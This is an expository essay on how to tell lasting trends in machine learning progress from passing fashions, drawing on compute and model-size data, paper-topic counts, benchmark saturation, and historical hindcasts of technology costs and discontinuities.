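# Telling durable trends from passing fashions in machine learning progress

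## What counts as a trend and how trends end

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an algorithm adjusts a system to fit a large set of examples, instead of a programmer writing the system's rules by hand. Researchers often claim that a new design is taking over, that a new training method halves the cost, or that some quantity doubles every few months. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years rest largely on such claims, so it matters how many of these trends last and whether anything distinguishes the lasting ones early on. Nobody seems to have produced a single figure for how many last. The evidence is scattered across histories of other technologies, counts of papers, repeat experiments, and old forecasts that can now be checked, and people use the word "trend" for quite different things.

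### Some basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design in which each piece of a text can draw information directly from the other pieces. Most of today's large language models use it. These models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

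A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. The simplest form is error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are the fitted constants. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11 percent.

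Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so a straight line means a constant rate of growth. For example, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Big differences look small on this axis. A line that climbs 0.7 orders of magnitude a year is hard to tell by eye from one that climbs 0.6, yet after five years they differ by a factor of three.

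### Popularity, claimed gains and measured rates

The most visible sort of trend is the popularity of a method. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the topics of 13,388 papers that users of the developer site Hugging Face upvoted between May 2023 and April 2026. Reinforcement learning surged to the top in mid-2025, which shows what researchers were writing and reading about but doesn't show how well the method worked.

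A claimed gain is different because an experiment can settle it. Optimizers, for example, are the procedures that set how far each parameter moves at each step of training. AdamW is the usual choice, and papers regularly announce faster alternatives. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, tuning each one properly, and found much smaller gains over AdamW than earlier papers had reported. Even the best alternatives' speedups shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The tests stopped at that size, so the speedup for much larger models is unknown.

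Another kind of trend is a measured rate, such as Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute. A rate like this can continue without any particular method succeeding. Training compute kept climbing through 2023 and 2024 even though models were getting smaller, because developers trained them on more text.

### Five ways a trend can end

Model size is the clearest case of a **reversal**. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Erdil traced the parameter counts of OpenAI's models from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. After that the leading models shrank. Erdil estimated from GPT-4o's price and speed that it had around 200 billion parameters, though this could be off by a factor of two. One cause was that demand grew so much that running the models began to cost more than training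 them, which favored small models trained for longer. Another was a revised scaling law, which showed developers that they were putting too much of their compute into size and too little into data. Erdil judged this second cause a one-time effect and did not expect the shrinking to continue.

The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that DeepSeek plans a model with 8 trillion. These totals are less comparable with older ones, because in most of these models only a small part of the network works on any one token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, so it is nine times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters but less than a third of its size by active ones. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) cites the market research firm Omdia, which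 puts growth at only about 5 percent a year since 2021. The same history can look like a reversal, a recovery or a stall, depending on the start date, the models included and whether total or active parameters are counted.

More often the direction stays the same and the **slope changes**. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Over three years, the first rate would multiply the starting figure by 216 and the second by about 16. Slopes can also steepen. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. At the frontier, it rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

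Statisticians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break and have standard ways to look for one. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, used a Chow scan on one of its measures. The scan tries each model's release date that leaves at least three models on either side. For each date, it fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then computes how much better the two lines fit than a single line does. *TasteVal* took the best date, 11 December 2025, as the break. Because a scan like this always returns some best date, the error range should include uncertainty about the date. *TasteVal* therefore picked the date again in each of 1,000 resamplings of its data, since holding it fixed would have made the new doubling time look more certain than it was.

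Whether a change in a trend counts as a break can also depend on a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found its best candidate for a break in April 2024, when the yearly rise in capability went from 0.352 to 0.689 on its scale. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 required to count as an acceleration.

A **rival** can also replace a method. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers in Du and colleagues' collection mentioned RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. By early 2025, about 65 percent mentioned GRPO, a newer technique that scores a batch of answers to the same question against one another, and mentions of RLHF had dropped away. RLHF faded as a research topic while reinforcement learning as a whole was growing, so a 2024 forecast of "more RLHF" would have been wrong, even though it would have sounded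 much like the correct forecast of "more reinforcement learning".

**Absorption** happens when a method becomes so ordinary that researchers stop mentioning it, which looks just like decline in a count of papers. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, using the words in their titles and abstracts. The multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network of stacked layers, was the leading topic of the early 1990s. It later declined and illustrates their group of declining topics, but it is the direct forerunner of the deep networks in their rising group. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) reports the same problem with the preprint server arXiv, whose category for neural computing had declined since the 2010s while neural techniques spread everywhere else.

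A method can seem to be fading while it is still widely used, for several reasons. Authors use abstracts to say what is new, so they stop mentioning a technique there once everyone uses it. (The sociologist Robert K. Merton called the equivalent in citations "obliteration by incorporation": an idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source.) Successful methods also split into variants with their own names, which a count of the original name misses. And most studies report a method's share of papers, which can fall while its use grows. If 100 of 1,000 papers mention a method one year and 300 of 6,000 do five years later, mentions have tripled but the share has halved. Du and colleagues place large language models in the "trough of disillusionment" on roughly these grounds, since their share of topics was falling even as the number of papers grew. Looking at what current systems contain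 is a better way to check whether a method has been absorbed.

Finally, a trend may seem to stall because its **yardstick** has stopped working. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and a model passes each one if its fix gets through a set of tests. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, but the scores were an unreliable measure of progress because faulty tests lowered them and leaked answers raised them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably, of which 59.4 percent had faulty tests or descriptions. Those 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so if none of them were passable, a model could not score above about 84 percent without leaked answers, however good it was. Every frontier model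 that OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, evidently from its training data.

A measure can also have too low a ceiling to track further progress. The research nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded task set nearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the best models. Beyond that point, the measure can't show how the underlying ability changes.

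### How many lasted?

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a given way. The reference class is the set of cases someone has chosen as comparable. Both are harder to determine than they sound, as the ten invented claims below illustrate. "Full strength" means the method is still as popular, the gain still as large, or the growth still as fast as first claimed, within some fixed margin.

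| Invented claim | Kind | Full strength after 2 years | Full strength after 5 years | Survives in some form after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Popularity | Yes | No | Yes, absorbed |
| B | Popularity | Yes | No | No, replaced |
| C | Popularity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Popularity | No | No | No, reversed |
| E | Gain | No | No | Yes, a third of the size |
| F | Gain | No | No | Yes, half the size |
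| G | Gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H | Gain | No | No | No, vanished on re-test |
| I | Rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| J | Rate | Yes | No | Yes, at half the slope |
| **Lasted** | | **6 of 10** | **3 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

Of the ten claims, three lasted five years under the strict definition and seven under the loose one. Six lasted two years under the strict definition. For a forecaster who wants the odds for a new claim about a growth rate, the closest reference class is I and J. One of those two kept its full strength, but two cases are too few to give reliable odds. Adding the other eight makes the sample larger but fills it mostly with claims of another kind, and there is no general statistical solution to this problem.

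Published figures differ in the same way. Of the 150 topics in Zhou and colleagues' study, 45 rose, 71 held steady and 34, fewer than a quarter, declined. *Can We `Feel' the Temperature of Knowledge?* (2020) tracked 16 research topics with a citation-based measure and found that nine, more than half, rose and then fell. Both results can be right, because the studies covered different topics and used different measures.

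A trend therefore counts as durable only if it continued to hold, for a stated period and within a stated margin, on data gathered after someone first claimed it. Later data is needed because a line fitted to old points will fit those points whatever comes next.

### Which trends get remembered and tested

Selection bias arises when the cases under study differ systematically from the ones left out. Relying on memory can cause it. Someone who drew up the invented list from memory five years later would probably recall A, C, G, I and J and forget the rest. Three of those five kept full strength and all five survive in some form, which is a much better record than that of the full list.

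Memory can also mislead us about neglected ideas. Most scientists can name a discovery that their field ignored for years, and the usual example is Mendel's work on heredity. Glänzel's *The myth of delayed recognition* describes a search through the citation histories of 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, in which such cases were rare. People remember stories of overlooked methods that finally succeed partly because such stories are unusual, so they are a poor guide to whether any particular overlooked method will succeed.

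Machine learning methods usually become popular after beating a benchmark by a large margin, according to *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020). A method therefore tends to attract attention when its results look best, and some part of an exceptional result is often luck or extra tuning. Later results will tend to be weaker even when the method is sound. Researchers also mostly re-test well-known methods, so re-tests alone can't show whether famous claims fail more or less often than claims in general.

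The standard data sets also have gaps. Du and colleagues' data set covers only the 2 to 3 percent of arXiv papers that users voted up. Epoch AI's compute records cover only notable models that developers announced publicly and whose training compute it can estimate. Below the frontier, the true number of models could easily be four times its projections. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI.

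## How well past rates predicted the future in other technologies

Most measured trends in machine learning are too young to check over ten or twenty years, but older technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals have decades of yearly cost records. A researcher can extend a trend from a past year, using only the data available then, and compare the result with what followed. Forecasters call this test a hindcast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of hindcasts.

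"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) began with 66 series of costs or prices, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that had improved at a statistically significant rate. For each technology and each possible starting year, it averaged the five most recent yearly changes in cost, assumed that this average would continue, and forecast every later year in the data up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

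That number overstates the evidence, because the forecasts overlap and long series produce far more of them than short ones. Going by the lengths of the series, US milk alone accounts for about 1,270 forecasts, or one in five. The results seem robust to this, since Farmer and Lafond got a similar pattern when they gave each technology equal weight and when they removed a random half of the technologies.

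The 13 dropped series, which include crude oil, gasoline, corn, sugar and nuclear electricity, matter more for a base rate. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, but they judged improvement from the whole of each series, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, and the selection removes this sort of failure. The hindcasts therefore show how well one can forecast a technology that turns out to improve, which is easier than forecasting one that may not.

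The share of costs that were dropped, 13 out of 66 or about a fifth, is also not the missing failure rate. Crude oil was dropped, but people may never have claimed that its cost was trending downward. Some of the other dropped costs were falling. Brazilian ethanol got about 5 percent cheaper a year over 25 years of data, but so unevenly that it failed the test.

### Where the forecast errors come from

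Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, the technology's long-run average yearly change, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A drift of −0.5 means that the cost falls by about 39 percent a year. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes the cost up one year, later changes start from the higher level. Fitting a straight line to the data assumes instead that the cost will return to the line, and Farmer and Lafond found that this gave worse forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

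The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the last m yearly changes. Their average is simply the total change over those m years divided by m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times this estimate to the current value of y. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Variances of independent shocks add up, so the second part has a variance of τK². An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the first part contributes τ²K²/m. The total is K²(τ + τ²/m). The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, and sometimes gets a value that is much too small. Allowing for this gives the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K²:

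(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future random changes, so more past data can't reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope. It starts smaller but grows faster, and the two are equal when τ = m, so most of the error comes from the slope estimate when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The fraction in front doubles the squared error when m is 5, but adds only about 12 percent when m is 20.

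Farmer and Lafond found that the hindcast errors grew with the horizon in about the way the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. They attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Such runs make shocks cancel out more slowly and can make five lucky years look like a steep trend. The autocorrelation parameter averaged about 0.25 across individual series, but matching the errors required a value of 0.63. Because they chose that value to fit the errors, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance, although the single value did fit 20 horizons.

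Forecasts improved as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16. This suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable, since older data would have made the forecasts worse if rates had changed often. The series did contain structural breaks, but not enough to ruin the forecasts. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Few series are long enough to test this, so it is only weak evidence that improvement tends to slow down.

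### A worked example

Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. Across the 53 series, K was on average about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this, and suggest that investors may be trading risk against return or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. For a technology with a drift of −0.5, the relation gives K ≈ 0.40. The table applies the formula without autocorrelation. An error factor of 3 means that the actual cost is typically three times the forecast or a third of it.

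| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error factor, 5 years of data | Typical error factor, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 22 | 5.1 |

With five years of data, the five-year forecast is a 12-fold fall, but anything from a 2-fold to a 70-fold fall would not be surprising. For a slow technology that improves by 5 percent a year, with 20 years of data, the typical error at five years is only about 17 percent.

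The formula also gives a way to estimate whether a trend will last. The chance that the fast technology improves at less than half the forecast rate over the next five years is about 19 percent with five years of data and 11 percent with 20. Autocorrelation increases the forecast error. With the parameter at 0.63, the five-year error with 20 years of data rises from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 4. Individual technologies also differ from the average relation. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 but a K of only 0.24, so their costs were much easier to predict than the table implies.

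Using 33 years of solar panel price changes and allowing for autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 percent that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They estimated a chance of about 20 percent that the price would fall at less than half its historical rate over the same period. It was therefore much safer to predict that solar would keep getting cheaper than to predict that it would do so at nearly the historical rate.

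### Does progress follow time or production?

Moore's law was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying airplane manufacture, holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of the total number ever produced.

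Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law performed slightly better than Moore's. One of the more complicated formulas, which combined the two, fit past data well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the final comparison. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

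Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage saving per doubling is also a fixed percentage saving per year. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23 percent. Combined with the growth rate of production, this implies a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, which matches the fall they measured directly. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though they gave it the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

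Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when production stops growing. Cumulative solar production was doubling about every two years. If factories had then held their yearly output constant, the next doubling would have taken nearly four years, the one after that more than seven, and the third almost fifteen. Wright's law would predict a sharp slowdown in progress, while Moore's law would predict none. The historical data can hardly show which is right, because output rarely fell for long in these industries. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production.

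A forecaster who uses Wright's law still has to decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines the cost of electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water. Its projections differed materially depending on whether experience with one design or in one region carried over to the others, even with the same assumed cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production.

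### How often progress jumps

Pooled forecast errors provide little information about rare, very large jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) surveys these jumps. It is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

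| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from only ten events, because one event can affect several measures. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32 percent, which is best read as a loose upper bound. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for trends that were likely to contain jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions. Some of the histories also cover thousands of years. On average, there was about one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend, or about a 1 percent chance in any given decade. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately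 counts "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, and guesses that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 percent of the 50.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which also fit the data. Even a real jump can be a poor guide to what comes next. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that, on many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

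Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends tracked something closer to what a product was for, and none of those had a large jump. Neither of the AI cases had a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

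A change in the rate of progress may matter more for forecasting than the jump itself. Grace counted fairly sharp changes in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a new class of ceramics produced a jump in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

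### How one curve can contain several methods

Individual methods often improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as they near their limits. A technology can keep improving for much longer than any of its methods if a new one takes over as the old one levels off. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew from 1956 to 2018 without any single jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, even though engineers switched from copper to optical fiber during that time.

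The long-run growth rate then depends on how much each new method raises the limit and how often new methods arrive. If each one raises it tenfold and a new one arrives every five years, growth averages 58 percent a year. If the gap stretches to ten years, growth falls to 26 percent, even though each method still raises the limit tenfold. The gaps may not stay the same length.

Whether the handover from an old method to a new one looks smooth depends on how good the new method is when it enters the record. Usually it starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and overtakes it, so the record bends upward without a break. Transatlantic flight was different because airplanes could not enter the record until they had the range to cross an ocean. The first airplanes, in 1903, were no faster than ocean liners would be a few years later. Their speed improved for 16 years without affecting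 the transatlantic record. By the time a plane had the range to cross in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have predicted this jump by tracking the range and speed of airplanes, but not from the record for crossings alone.

Sometimes no new technology arrives to continue a trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at around 3,500 km/h. A faster aircraft may well have been possible, but nobody had enough reason to pay for one.

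### Whether to expect an exponential to continue

People who forecast AI disagree about how much of this evidence supports a general rule that exponential trends continue. Supporters of the rule argue that skeptics tend to see correctly that the method currently driving a trend will run out, but wrongly conclude that the trend will too, because they overlook replacements that nobody has invented yet. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples: the United Nations kept wrongly predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept making the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

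The usual reply is that all growth eventually ends. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* argues that long-run growth only looks exponential because it is a stack of S-curves, which will run out, and that a model of growth is incomplete unless it includes the inputs being used up. This is true, but it doesn't tell us when growth will end. One commenter on the piece objected that people who use this fact to make predictions tend to be as wrong as those who ignore it.

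The date is hard to find because an S-curve and an exponential are nearly identical early on. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached, so at 10 percent of the limit, growth is still at 90 percent of its original rate. For the fast technology in the worked example, growth would slow from 0.50 to 0.45 a year. Even with 20 years of data, the uncertainty in the slope is about 0.09, so this slowdown would be too small to detect. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* likewise argues that forecasters need to estimate the strength of the slowing force, which may not show up in the early data at all. Attempts to fit S-curves to AI results, such as *Position* (2026), face the same problem.

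World population is the standard counterexample to the rule that past growth rates continue. It grew at an increasing rate for centuries, reaching about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s. Had that rate continued, there would now be around 11 billion people. There are a little over 8 billion, because the growth rate has been falling since then and the total has risen steadily by about a billion every 12 years. Exponential growth ended about sixty years ago, although defenders of extrapolation have replied that predictions of its end have a notoriously bad record, which may be true of the more alarming ones. The world economy is a similar case. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Fitted to data from 1300 to 1950, the model implied infinite growth in the later twentieth century.

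Few people would dispute the defenders' weaker claim that the trend deserves some weight, but it is hard to decide how much. Astral Codex Ten proposes using Lindy's law when a trend's causes are unknown. Under this law, the median guess is that the trend will continue for as long as it already has, and a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22 percent.

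An estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on the start date, which should be the last time the trend changed shape. The Epoch Capabilities Index changed slope in September 2024, less than two years before Astral Codex Ten made its estimate, so counting from then gives a more than 50 percent chance of another change within two years. The rule also assumes that people come across a trend at a random point in its life, but they are more likely to notice one that has just had a very good run.

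A single rule for all exponentials therefore seems too broad. The hindcasts support extrapolating the unit cost of a technology that is already improving, with wide margins of error, but they give much less support for extrapolating quantities such as population or sales. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does, and their solar example supports this. They noted that if solar energy kept growing on trend, it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, which is only part of energy use. The simple exponential was much too high, although the official scenarios they compared it with were too low.

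### What does not carry over to AI

A kilowatt-hour is the same product in every decade. Some products in Farmer and Lafond's data do change (a television from 1970 is a poor match for a modern one), but AI has no natural unit of capability at all, and its benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Measuring a long AI trend usually requires combining several measures, which adds a source of error that the formula leaves out.

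AI trends are also short, and having many data points doesn't fix this. In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Fifty model releases in three years therefore give a better estimate of the noise than three yearly figures do, but not a better estimate of the slope. Extra points improve the slope estimate only to the extent that the scatter comes from measurement error rather than lasting changes in the pace of progress. A trend can therefore look much more reliable than it is when a chart shows many points along a straight line.

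Some AI trends are faster than any in the hindcasts. The fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84, while training compute has been growing at about 1.6 a year on the same logarithmic scale. Nobody knows whether the relation between speed and noise holds at that speed. Compute also depends heavily on how much companies choose to spend, so it may behave more like production than like cost.

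AI Impacts counted a gain as a jump only if it equaled at least ten years of progress, a definition that would miss most of the breaks in trend that matter for AI. At fivefold growth a year, ten years of progress is a factor of nearly ten million. A sudden 25-fold gain would make almost any forecast for the next few years wrong, but it equals only two years of progress, so it wouldn't count. The survey also covered only sudden accelerations, so it gives no estimate of how often progress stalls.

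## What counts of papers show about rising and falling topics

The popularity of a method has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it by counting papers. They collect titles and abstracts, identify the topics or techniques each one mentions, and track each topic's share of papers over the years. In these counts, broad areas of research tend to last much longer than the techniques within them. The counts are much less informative about how long a typical technique lasts.

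### What rose and what fell

*Topic Space Trajectories* covers about 61,000 abstracts from 32 journals and conferences, dating from 1969 to 2018. It uses an algorithm to find 22 groups of words that tend to occur together, and treats each abstract as a mixture of these groups. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2019) uses a simpler method, counting words in every abstract in arXiv's AI section from 1993 to November 2018. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) splits 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022 into seven periods and groups the topics of each period into themes. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) has the largest count, with 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025, found by searching titles and abstracts from all of science for 255 techniques.

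| Study | Main rises | Main falls |
|---|---|---|
| *Topic Space Trajectories* | Optimization, Bayesian inference, recommender systems; neural networks from about 2010 | Planning and reasoning; neural networks before 2010; later, clustering and search engines |
| Hao | Machine learning from the late 1990s, neural networks from the early 2010s, then reinforcement learning | Knowledge-based systems, which rely on hand-written rules |
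| Belfiore and colleagues | Deep learning, sensors | Expert systems, reasoning, genetic algorithms |
| Méndez Isla and colleagues | Deep learning after 2015, large language models after 2022 | Linear and logistic regression, genetic algorithms, data mining; convolutional networks after 2021 |

The studies mostly agree where they overlap. They show that learning from data replaced hand-written rules, and that neural networks lost ground in the 1990s and returned around 2010. A count of papers in 2005 would have shown neural networks in decline, so a fall in popularity does not prove that a method is finished.

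Hao noticed that a different technique had led the field in each decade: neural networks in the 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist Hao interviewed, expected the 2020s to be no different, which meant the era of deep learning might soon end. Instead, deep learning kept growing in Méndez Isla and colleagues' count. Within it, convolutional networks (AlexNet's type, which scans an image with small filters) leveled off and declined after 2021, while large language models grew fastest. The leading technique did change, but to another kind of deep network. Hao's pattern also rested on just five changeovers, and its categories ranged in breadth from a whole school of thought, symbolic AI, to a single method, the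 support vector machine.

A topic's breadth matters in other sciences too. *What's next?* (Ofer and Linial, 2023) followed 125 mostly biomedical topics in PubMed, a database of medical and life science papers. The share of papers about RNA was stable for three decades. In that time, two narrower RNA topics, CRISPR and long noncoding RNA, each grew about tenfold within ten years, and ribozymes peaked around 2000. A forecast that a broad field will stay popular is therefore safer than a forecast about one technique, but less useful.

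### Support vector machines

A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The method became popular in the mid-1990s as a more efficient alternative to neural networks. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (Glauner, Du and colleagues, 2017) ranked the key phrases in 53,526 abstracts from 2007 to mid-2016, and "support vector machine" came first, ahead of "neural network". The ranking pools all the years, so it doesn't show the change partway through. In Hao's yearly counts, neural networks pulled away from support vector machines and the other rivals after 2012.

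Support vector machines declined as a share of research but stayed in use. *Topic Space Trajectories* describes them as still widely used, a claim based on knowledge of the field rather than measurement. Standard software libraries such as scikit-learn still include them, and they remain a sensible choice for small data sets. Counts of abstracts miss most of this routine use.

Glauner and colleagues also compared their ten leading topics with a 2007 list of the ten most influential data mining algorithms. Only the support vector machine appeared on both. Experts helped choose the 2007 list, which contains only algorithms, while the later list ranks phrases and includes "data set" and "objective function", so the overlap should not be read as a 10 percent survival rate over a decade. Tree-based classifiers missed the later top ten even though, as Glauner and colleagues note, they had become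 popular.

### What a count of words can't show

The same word can mean different things in different fields. Méndez Isla and colleagues had to leave "GPT" out of their counts for pharmacology, where it is the name of a liver enzyme, and "neural network" out of their counts for neuroscience, where it may refer to a real brain.

Different words can also mean the same thing. A count of "web site" would collapse after 2001, when people began to write "website" instead. PNNL, a US government laboratory, developed ways to detect such changes, based on the hypothesis that a new technology's vocabulary becomes more specialized and turns into new but related terms.

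Both the choice of sources and the counting rule can create apparent trends. In *Topic Space Trajectories*, the share of some topics rose and fell every other year because IJCAI, a large conference, met only every two years until 2015. For their yearly trends, Méndez Isla and colleagues gave each paper a weight of one and divided it among the techniques the paper mentioned. If papers that once mentioned only convolutional networks started mentioning Transformers too, the share of convolutional networks would halve, even if the number of papers mentioning them stayed the same. This could account for some of their decline after 2021.

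A count of mentions also doesn't measure approval of a method, because papers that introduce it, use it or report beating it all add to the same total.

### A rough survival rate

None of these studies reports how often a leading topic stays in the lead, but Belfiore and colleagues published enough detail for a rough estimate. They called a theme a "motor" theme in a given period if its links to other themes and the links among its own topics were both stronger than average. They traced eight themes through the seven periods.

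Five of the eight were motor themes at some point before 2010: machine learning, reasoning, data mining, genetic algorithms (which improve solutions by mutating and recombining them) and robots. Of these five, only machine learning was a motor theme in 2020–22, and it had not been one for the previous 25 years.

Using every period gives a slightly better estimate. Each case in the table pairs a motor theme from one period with its status one or two periods later. The periods are five years long, except the last, which is just over two.

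| | Cases | Still a motor theme | Present, but not a motor theme | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period later | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Two periods later | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

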